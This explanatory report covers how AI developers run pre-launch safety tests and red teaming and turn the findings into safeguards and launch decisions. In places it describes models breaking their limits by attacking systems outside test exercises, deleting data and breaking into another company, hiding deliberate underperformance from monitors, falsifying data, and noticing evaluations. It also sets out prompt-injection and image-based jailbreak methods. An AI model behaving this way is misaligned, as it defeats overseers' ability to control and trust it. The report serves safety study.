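# From Model Safety Assessment to Deployment-Wide Mitigation: How AI Developers Turn Test Findings into Lasting Protections

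## The stages between a safety test and a protected product

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test a new model for dangerous abilities and failures before launch, often in the last few days or weeks. The tests produce a list of problems. Building protections against those problems, and keeping the protections working in every product that runs on the model, is a separate job that lasts as long as people use the model.

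In 2025, several developers released their newest models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Such a release requires a test result, a decision by someone with the authority to hold the launch, engineers to build the safeguards, and people to keep them running afterwards.

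### Models, systems and products

A model is the trained AI itself, which takes in text, images or sound and produces an answer. Most people use a model only as part of a system, in which developers combine it with a chat window, filters, web search and other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

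A product is what a customer opens or buys. ChatGPT is both a product and a system. A shop's customer-service chatbot can be another product on the same model, if the shop's software sends each question to OpenAI through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The consumer app and the API are two routes of access to the model. Others include cloud resellers, agent products that carry out tasks on a computer, the developer's internal use, and the accounts of contractors and outside evaluators.

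Definitions of "system" vary. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Scale AI, uses a broader definition that also includes monitoring, engineering staff and users. It does so because a developer can ban an abusive user or patch a weakness after launch, and a test of the model alone doesn't reflect either measure.

A test of the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the product's risk. The product may be safer than the model because a filter catches what the model misses. But Wang and colleagues point out that a harmless model can become harmful once developers connect it to tools that run code or make payments. An assistant may safely create a sensitive image and save it on the user's own machine, but with an e-mail tool it can send the same image to the wrong person. Which content is acceptable also depends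 on the product's purpose. A crime scene that suits a novelist's writing aid would be inappropriate in a program that teaches children arithmetic.

Microsoft's experience with Bing Chat, its first product to use OpenAI's GPT-4, is direct evidence that a careful model test can leave product risks undiscovered. Microsoft describes two rounds of testing in *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. More than 20 specialists first probed the raw model, without any Microsoft protections, to find as many risks as they could. Once the product had taken shape, more than 50 specialists attacked it with its protections in place. They started from the first round's list of risks and still found new ones. This is the company's account of its own work, and it doesn't give a count of the new risks. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming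 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) likewise treats attacks on the complete system as the core of red teaming. Real attackers go for the weakest link, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) puts it, and that link may be ordinary software rather than the model.

### The basic terms

The shop's chatbot can serve for all the examples here. Suppose that it can look up orders and customers' addresses.

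A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, including harmful tasks. Evaluators usually reduce the model's protections first, because a refusal would hide the ability. They might give the model behind the chatbot a hundred short programs with known security holes and count how many holes it finds. *Red teaming* is an attempt to make a model or product fail or cause harm. For example, a tester might pose as a courier to talk the chatbot out of a customer's address. The UK Government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) distinguishes the two by method. Evaluations such as benchmarks give numbers that others can easily reproduce, while red teamers examine the system as an adversary would.

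A *finding* is a recorded safety problem, with the conditions that produce it and an estimate of its severity. A report that "the chatbot leaks addresses" becomes a finding when it adds that this happened in three of forty attempts, in the web version, each time after the tester claimed to be a courier, and that the harm could be serious. The conditions matter because a failure rate depends on which attacks the testers try. Wang and colleagues give the example of a red team that tries one attack, succeeds and stops, and so reports a failure rate of 100 percent. If the team also tries 99 attacks that fail, the rate drops to 1 percent, though the model has not changed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that teams decide beforehand which version of the model to test, which threat to consider and what access the testers get. Without those details, an engineer may be unable to reproduce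 the problem, let alone repair it.

A *mitigation*, or fix, is any change that lowers the risk. The shop could remove the chatbot's access to addresses, which requires no AI engineering. A *safeguard* is a technical mitigation that prevents or detects harm, such as extra training that teaches the model to refuse requests for personal details. A *classifier* is a smaller model that labels the system's inputs or outputs as harmful or acceptable, much as a spam filter sorts e-mail. The shop could use one to check each reply and block any that contained a home address. If it also blocked the shop's own address, that would be a *false positive*. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, the tester might ask for a scene from a play in which a shop assistant reads the address aloud.

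### Seven stages

The work from test to lasting protection can be divided into seven stages, though this simplifies the process. Companies name their teams differently, and one person may fill several roles. Bengio and colleagues also note that the public knows little about how developers safeguard and deploy their most advanced models.

| Stage | Who usually does the work | What passes to the next stage |
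|---|---|---|
| Assess | Evaluators and the red team, often with outside experts | Findings, ranked by severity |
| Decide | The executives responsible for the launch, with advice from safety staff | A launch decision and a list of required fixes, each with an owner |
| Build | Safeguard engineers, with the teams that train the model and make the products | A working fix and a description of what it should stop |
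| Test the fix | The red team and evaluators | Results: what the fix stops, what it misses, what it blocks wrongly |
| Extend | Product teams, platform engineers and partners such as cloud resellers | A list of the routes of access with the fix, and of those still without it |
| Hand over | The launch team and operations staff together | Instructions, alarms, open problems and a named owner |
| Operate | Operations staff: monitors, investigators, engineers on call | New findings, which go back to the first stage |

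After a test reveals a problem, somebody has to measure how common it is before a decision is made, because a single bad answer proves only that the failure can happen. At Microsoft, the Bing Chat red team worked in weekly sprints and reported its findings in writing to colleagues responsible for measurement and mitigation. Those colleagues used the examples as seeds for much larger test sets, and the results helped them choose which fixes to make first. People with authority over the launch then make the decision. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have internal panels for this, and the UK Government suggested that named individuals should be accountable for the key decisions. Most large developers have also published a safety framework that links certain test results to certain protections.

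In the building stage, a fix's reach depends on where engineers put it. Refusal training changes the model itself, so it affects every product that runs on that version. A classifier sits outside the model and protects only the routes it is connected to. An account ban works only where the developer can tell one user from another. Teams often combine these layers so that one catches what another misses. However, Wang and colleagues observe that a classifier may add nothing if it misses the same requests that the model fails to refuse. They advise testing each safeguard both on its own and as part of the full system.

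The fourth stage includes checking whether a fix works. The Frontier Model Forum describes re-running the evaluations after the fix. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add a check that the fix has not created new problems, and they consider red teaming without such follow-through a mere performance. Repeating earlier tests after a change is called *regression testing*, a term from software engineering.

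Extending the fix is hard because a few models underlie a great many applications. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. A fix outside the model does not spread this way, so someone has to install it on each route, and the developer may not know every application its customers have built. A fix's *coverage* is the share of routes, or of risky traffic, on which it is active.

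The launch team eventually moves on to the next model, and operations staff take over monitoring, investigations, repairs and any legal duties to report incidents. A handover needs *exit criteria*, conditions that both sides agree in advance and that the launch team must meet before it leaves. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the operators can still change. Wang and colleagues are fairly optimistic that a developer can detect a new attack and quickly add a safeguard, as long as it keeps the model on its own servers. Bengio and colleagues stress that repairs after deployment disrupt services and that current post-deployment measures have limited effect. They can both be right, because adjusting a filter is a smaller change than retraining a model on which thousands of customers have built their software.

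The stages also overlap. Microsoft tested Bing Chat every week while engineers were still building it, and developers can release a product to a small group to find problems before the wider release.

### A short history

Red teaming began as a war game. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise called *Kriegsspiel* in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the method to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators imitated attackers on classified systems to find weaknesses to fix. In the 1990s, "tiger teams" of hired experts did similar work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how attackers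 might exploit AI, described how a red team attacks its own organisation and a blue team responds, and recommended the practice for AI. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have since adopted too narrow a version of red teaming. People used the older exercises to question a plan before carrying it out, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in existing models.

The developers' own procedures are much newer. OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists for GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually had 41, in fields from chemistry to law. In 2023 several developers started to publish safety frameworks. That October, shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit, the UK Government collected current and proposed practice in its "emerging processes" paper, which lists nine processes, from risk thresholds fixed in advance to audits of training data. These were explicitly optional, but the paper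 recommended that developers have processes ready for responding to evaluation results and test again after deployment. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

### An invented finding

A chatbot may refuse a request for dangerous instructions when it arrives in one message, but supply them piece by piece when the user splits the request over several. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models trained against single-message jailbreaks remained highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation.

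A red teamer finds the problem during the assessment, but the company could lose the finding immediately if the report kept only the last message, which looks innocent. The executives make a fix a condition of launch, provided that the finding reaches them and isn't hidden in an average over thousands of single-message tests. Safeguard engineers set out to build a classifier that reads whole conversations. Short of time, they might settle for one that reads each message separately and so can't detect a request split across several. The red team tests the fix, but if it repeats only the original conversation, it will miss other ways of splitting the request. Product teams turn on the classifier in the consumer app but overlook a cloud reseller's version. At the handover, the launch team passes on the alarm without saying who should respond to it. A year later, an operations engineer shortens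 the stretch of conversation that the classifier reads to save computing power, and nobody reruns the old test.

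## How a short pre-launch assessment is run and what it can show

Before a launch, a developer usually chooses the threats to look for, gives testers a model close to the final one, runs automated benchmarks, asks experts to probe the model by hand, and writes up the results. Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, and it describes this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI recruits outside testers and uses their results. Both papers are companies' accounts of their own practice, and they give many examples of problems that testers found but no count of those they missed.

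### Choosing the threats

Testers with a few days can't try everything. Microsoft's team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. It describes each case under five headings: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. For example, the system might be an assistant that summarises a user's e-mail, and the actor a scammer. The technique is to send the user a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant to show a malicious link. The weakness is that language models have trouble distinguishing instructions from text they are only supposed to read. The impact might be stolen data.

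Microsoft's team divides impacts into security, such as stolen data or passwords, and safety, such as hate speech or content that encourages self-harm. The actor who causes them need not be malicious. The team thinks it is probably worse for an ordinary user to encounter harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract the same content on purpose, but most research concerns attackers.

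OpenAI staff choose the initial topics because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then broaden or refine them. Ahmad and colleagues want each topic to include questions about who might be harmed and by whom or what. The topics vary by model. OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, while it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias for DALL-E 3, which makes images.

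### Testing against a product's own rules

Wang and colleagues argue that testers should base their choice of tests on the product's safety specification, which states what the product should and shouldn't do, and should test the product in the setting where people will use it.

No single list of forbidden outputs would suit every product, as the novelist's writing aid and the arithmetic program illustrate, and developers already disagree about what a model should refuse. Without a specification, a tester can't say what counts as a breach or how to measure one. "Financial misuse", for instance, is too vague to test, but a tester can check whether a banking assistant will make a payment that the account holder hasn't approved. Testing the model alone can't show this, yet Wang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which covered the model but not the setting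 in which it is used.

They also want the imagined attacker to be realistic. If an attacker reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer may ban the account for repeated suspicious requests. Someone who has downloaded the model can retrain it to remove its refusals, so a test that allows this attacker only clever prompts is too easy to pass. For a workplace assistant, some testers should act like ordinary office staff and others like an intruder who has logged in. If the simulated office is much simpler than a real one, the testers should report the difference.

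One objection is that the specification may be bad. A company that profits from an addictive chatbot could write rules that permit it, and the product would pass. Wang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They ask testers to look for harms outside the specification, and they acknowledge that research into AI's effects on society needs a standard of harm that doesn't come from the developer. General-purpose models are another difficulty because a model sold through an API can be used in many settings, so their argument is strongest for products with a narrow purpose. Their paper is a position paper rather than an experiment, but Microsoft's team found in its operations that applications built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks, which supports the argument.

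### Getting access to a near-final model

Testing an early version of the model leaves time to act on the findings, but a late version is closer to what customers will get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions that a developer could give to testers.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, without mitigations | The model's early abilities and unfamiliar risks | It is harder to use, may hide some abilities and doesn't represent the product |
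| Before launch, with some mitigations | Whether the model refuses, and what later training has added | It still doesn't represent the product's safety |
| Before launch, with safeguards on both model and product | How well many of the safeguards work | It may lack account bans and monitoring |
| After launch | How the whole product behaves | Users already have it |

Testers need more than one version of a model to learn both what it can do and how well the product's safeguards limit it. They may also need both API access, to send thousands of prompts, and access to the product's own interface, to test the model in conditions closer to ordinary use.

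OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how outside groups tested Astra before its launch in September 2026, when it was OpenAI's most capable widely released model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received one version with all its refusals and another without refusals on biological topics. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version for three days and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days.

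### Running automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score means little until the developer decides what score would be worrying. To judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat, OpenAI used 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. SecureBio had given such questions to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's warning threshold of 31%, which was OpenAI's estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

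Refusals can distort these scores. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the warning line of 80%, because it declined to answer many of them fully. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, above the line. OpenAI took the higher figure as a cautious upper limit.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In a test of protein design, the model was supposed to work out how many of five candidates were genuine, but some intermediate versions inferred the number from a setting whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by analysing the transcripts, which takes longer than recording the scores. In a cybersecurity test, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and broke in with that. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on that benchmark may be too high for this reason.

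### Probing by experts

Human testers look for problems that benchmarks miss. Microsoft's team drew eight lessons from its operations, most of them about the limits of standard tests.

| Lesson | Reason or example |
|---|---|
| Know what the system can do and where people will use it | A small model that can't read an encoded message needs no test for encoded attacks. A model that summarises patients' records can do more harm than the same model helping a writer. |
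| Simple attacks often suffice | They often work as well as attacks that require complex mathematics and full access to the model. |
| Red teaming differs from benchmarking | Benchmarks measure known harms, while red teamers can discover new ones. |
| Automation widens the search | Microsoft's PyRIT software generates variations of an attack and repeats them to estimate how often they work. |
| People remain essential | Automated graders are unreliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons science. |
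| Harmful content is common but hard to measure | One bad answer doesn't reveal how often it will recur or why it occurred, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. |
| Language models worsen old security risks and add new ones | Outdated software remains a danger, alongside instructions hidden in documents. |
| The work is never finished | The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. |

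OpenAI looks for testers with varied professions, education, ages, locations and languages. They may be individual specialists, academic groups or security companies. OpenAI gives them a description of the model and its safeguards, and either a set of topics or freedom to explore. Outside testers noticed that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice. Others got sexual images past the filters of the DALL-E image generator by describing things that looked similar, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Ahmad and colleagues count independence among the benefits of outside testing, but that independence is limited because OpenAI chooses the testers, the model version and the instructions.

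In four of Microsoft's five case studies, the weakness was in the model. One model that accepts images usually refused dangerous requests when testers typed them, but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on an image. In another case, testers got a model to run a scam and connected it to speech software so that it could talk to victims.

The weakness in the fifth case was an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool, in an application that used AI to process videos. Testers scanned the application's services, built a malicious video file and uploaded it. The file made the server send requests to internal resources that an outsider should not reach. Safety training of the model would not have prevented this attack, because the flaw was in ordinary software. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

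Other attacks combine the two kinds of weakness. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompts in a less common language to find the names of an application's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract users' private data. The model revealed the names and wrote the code, but the harm depended on what the application allowed that code to do.

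### Writing up the findings

OpenAI asks testers to record either the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, along with the type of problem, its severity, and the reasons for that rating. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy covers an example, they must write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. The voice imitation in GPT-4o raised a risk of fraud, but was also a defect because the assistant should have kept to its preset voices.

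The results can also become permanent tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like the ones testers had written on subjects such as misleading images and self-harm. It used a classifier to check whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. A few hours of an expert's work can thus produce a test that staff can easily rerun on later models. At Microsoft, product teams develop the mitigations after testing, sometimes through repeated rounds of testing and repair.

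Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming is expensive, exposes testers to disturbing material, and produces findings that go out of date as the product changes. They add that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding developers to account for the risks it uncovers.

### How much time testers get

In 2024, press accounts described OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o as compressed. OpenAI's own testing dates are compatible with that. Outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the 13 May launch, until late June. The dates don't show how long anyone had to test the version OpenAI released.

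The dispute returned in 2025 with OpenAI's o3. The *Financial Times* reported that testers had less than a week, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary source that contrasts this with more than six months for GPT-4. One tester told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. But METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, described three weeks of work on o3 and the related o4-mini. Both accounts can be true if some groups had more time than others. The comparison with GPT-4 is less well supported, because OpenAI began recruiting outside testers seven months before that launch but didn't state how long each of them had the model.

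*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers have made public. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some figures may be wrong. The table shows a selection, plus OpenAI's figure for Astra. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Time stated |
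|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

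The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most test methods. Only the GPT-5 assessment comes close to that. METR received the model four weeks before launch, though the evaluation took three weeks.

These figures show that some outside testers of leading models still get only days in 2026. They don't show that testing time has shrunk across the industry, because many developers publish no testing periods, the testers were doing different jobs, and a developer's own staff can start earlier than outsiders. Anthropic itself described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which UK AISI received a week before launch, as "fairly short notice". For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal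 assessment.

### What a clean result proves

A test without failures can't prove that a product is safe, but it can put an upper limit on how often the product fails. Suppose that testers ask the shop's chatbot for a customer's address 300 times and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, and each attempt is independent of the others, the probability of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

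(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. If the chatbot failed more often than that, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find no failures. Its true failure rate could be far lower, even zero, but 300 attempts can't reliably distinguish zero from 0.5%. If the product receives 2 million relevant requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 20,000 failures a day.

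| Attempts, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible on 2 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 100 |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 1 |

Real failure rates can easily be too low for a short test to detect. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Astra, and an automated monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, a rate of 0.063%. At the same rate, a test of 300 tasks would have had an 83% chance of finding nothing.

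The 3/n rule also holds only if the attempts are a fair sample of what users will send. They rarely are, and wording alone can change the result. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack systems outside the exercise. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A team that tried only the stricter wording would have seen far fewer attacks, and with 300 runs it would have had a 30% chance of seeing none.

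Repetition can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose testers try ten ways of asking for an address, 30 times each, and all 300 attempts fail. If success depends mainly on how the question is asked, the effective sample is closer to ten, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26% rather than 1%.

Attackers increase the risk because they don't send random requests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the winning prompt or post it online. A test of resistance to attack should therefore count a model as safe only if it withstands every attempt within a stated limit, as OpenAI does in one of its jailbreak tests. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used a similar measure for malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It estimated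 that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unrepresentative prompts can also exaggerate a risk. OpenAI builds some of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use. Such tests are useful for comparing two models, but they can't predict the number of failures after launch. A failure rate also doesn't show how severe the failures are. Wang and colleagues observe that one set of instructions for a biological weapon may matter more than a hundred minor breaches.

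### What a short test is likely to miss

Anthropic has said that pre-release auditing gave no warning of the company's summer 2026 incidents. Several kinds of failure are hard to find in a few days, however carefully testers work.

Long tasks are hard to test in a short assessment. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser without human guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. Testers with three days could run several such trials side by side but would have little time to correct a mistake like this and start again. UK AISI, which also had limited time with Astra, didn't complete its tests of whether the model could evade monitoring while doing longer tasks.

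Rare users are also easy to miss. If one user in 1,000 belongs to a particular group, a random sample of 300 users has a 74% chance of including none of them. Testers can seek out or imitate such people, but only if they think of the group first. Microsoft's team has posed as users who are grieving or considering self-harm. It also tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals trained only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. The team doesn't assume that this holds for languages with less training data. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about voice assistants, since tests with synthetic speech leave out background noise, interruptions and people who switch between languages.

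The product may also change after the test. When OpenAI had to repair a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking, it reported that its final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified. UK AISI couldn't test that configuration properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a critical commentary, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the repair. The product can also change after launch. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously presents different risks from a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

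Finally, a model may behave differently because it infers that it might be in a test. Apollo found that, at one high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given these mentions of evaluation and the short testing period, Apollo didn't regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

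More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested, but some suspicion remains. In the replay of coding tasks, OpenAI started from real conversations with its staff and simulated what happened next. When a second model was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still voiced suspicion in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. After OpenAI removed every task in which Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, though OpenAI could filter out only the suspicions that the models wrote down.

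Astra can keep quite a lot out of its written reasoning. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide deliberate errors, not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect an attempt by Astra to underperform in secret.

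Dismissing a failure because the model guessed it was in a test would be equally unsafe. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

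## How findings become launch decisions and required fixes

A red team may report dozens of problems shortly before a launch, and engineers can rarely fix all of them in time. Somebody has to triage them, which means deciding which ones matter most, who will fix them and by when, and whether the launch can go ahead in the meantime.

Majumdar and colleagues dismiss red teaming without follow-through as a performance. They want organisations to track each problem and rank it by risk, then repair it and check the repair. Without those steps, a company could truthfully announce that 50 experts attacked its model and still ship every weakness they found. Majumdar and colleagues don't demand that organisations address every risk their testers raise, only that they know about the risks before launch. A company that leaves a problem unfixed should therefore record the decision and who made it, so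 that people can later tell whether the risk was accepted or forgotten.

### Severity, owner and deadline

A severity rating combines how often a failure happens with how much harm it does. The shop's chatbot gave away a customer's address in three of forty attempts when the tester claimed to be a courier. Suppose that the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, and that in one of every thousand somebody falsely makes that claim. The expected number of leaks is then:

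10,000 × 0.001 × 3/40 = 0.75 a day, or about five a week

Forty attempts are too few for a precise estimate. With three failures in forty attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 20%, so the true number could be anywhere from one leak a week to two a day. Suppose the testers also found that the chatbot is rude in one conversation out of 200, or 50 rude replies a day. The leak should rank above the more frequent rudeness, even at the lowest estimate, because a leaked address can lead a stalker to a victim and the shop can't take it back.

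Developers' published frameworks cover only the most severe harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies. Companies also lack a shared scale for rating individual findings. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working with others in the industry on a common way to rate jailbreaks (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

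The owner should be someone who can make the repair. For the leaking chatbot, that is probably the engineer who controls the order database and could remove the chatbot's access to addresses in an afternoon. If the finding goes to the team that trains the model, a repair might take weeks and work less reliably.

A deadline is more useful if everyone knows what happens when it passes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a strict rule the company adopted for its own research. When automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. A launch date can easily have the opposite effect, because the product ships that day, even with safety questions unresolved,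 unless somebody stops it.

### The options before a launch

The simplest option is to fix the problem before launch, as OpenAI did when testers got sexual images past DALL-E's filters. This works if engineers can build and test the fix in the time available. If they can't, the company can launch with limits, such as switching off one feature, offering the model only to customers it has checked, or making the model refuse a wider range of requests. These limits also restrict honest users, and they help only if the company can separate the dangerous use from the rest.

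Delaying a launch makes sense if the risk is serious and the company could probably fix the problem with more time. Cancelling the launch is more drastic, but it can cost less if the fault comes from the model's training and a successor is already in development. A company can also accept the risk and launch.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, internal advisers who review a model's safeguards can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different launch conditions. They are supposed to keep their recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible, which favours limiting a launch over delaying it.

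### What the frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve describe protections for deployed models, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set them for halting development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are among the eight. The table shows their rules as of December 2025, when METR last compared them.

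| Framework | What happens when a model crosses a threshold | Who advises and who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | At "High", safeguards must be adequate before release. At "Critical", they must also be adequate during development. | The Safety Advisory Group recommends. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 | Anthropic must apply the security and deployment safeguards that match the threshold. | Staff and sometimes outside experts comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. |
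| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 | Staff must make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release. | A corporate governance body judges whether the safety case is adequate. |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Staff must reduce a "high" or "critical" risk to "medium" or "low". | Staff recommend a deployment. Executive officers or their delegates decide. |

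All four companies watch for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, but their similar-sounding thresholds differ. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates a model a "critical" risk if it makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to make. OpenAI might rate the same model only "High", because it reserves "Critical" for new threats or for models that can complete the whole process without human help.

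OpenAI's rules are unusually explicit about who can overrule whom. The Safety Advisory Group can't block a launch by withholding its advice, because the company's leaders may decide without it. Those leaders also appoint its members to one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision through its Safety and Security Committee. Before a release at Anthropic, the two decision-makers had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. At all four companies, the people who decide on the launch are also responsible for commercial success, and none of the frameworks gives an outside evaluator a vote.

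Competition can weaken these commitments. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its safety policy with version 3.0, built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

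### OpenAI's changing rules

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with Californian and European law, but it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite of OpenAI's safety rules after the Hugging Face breach.

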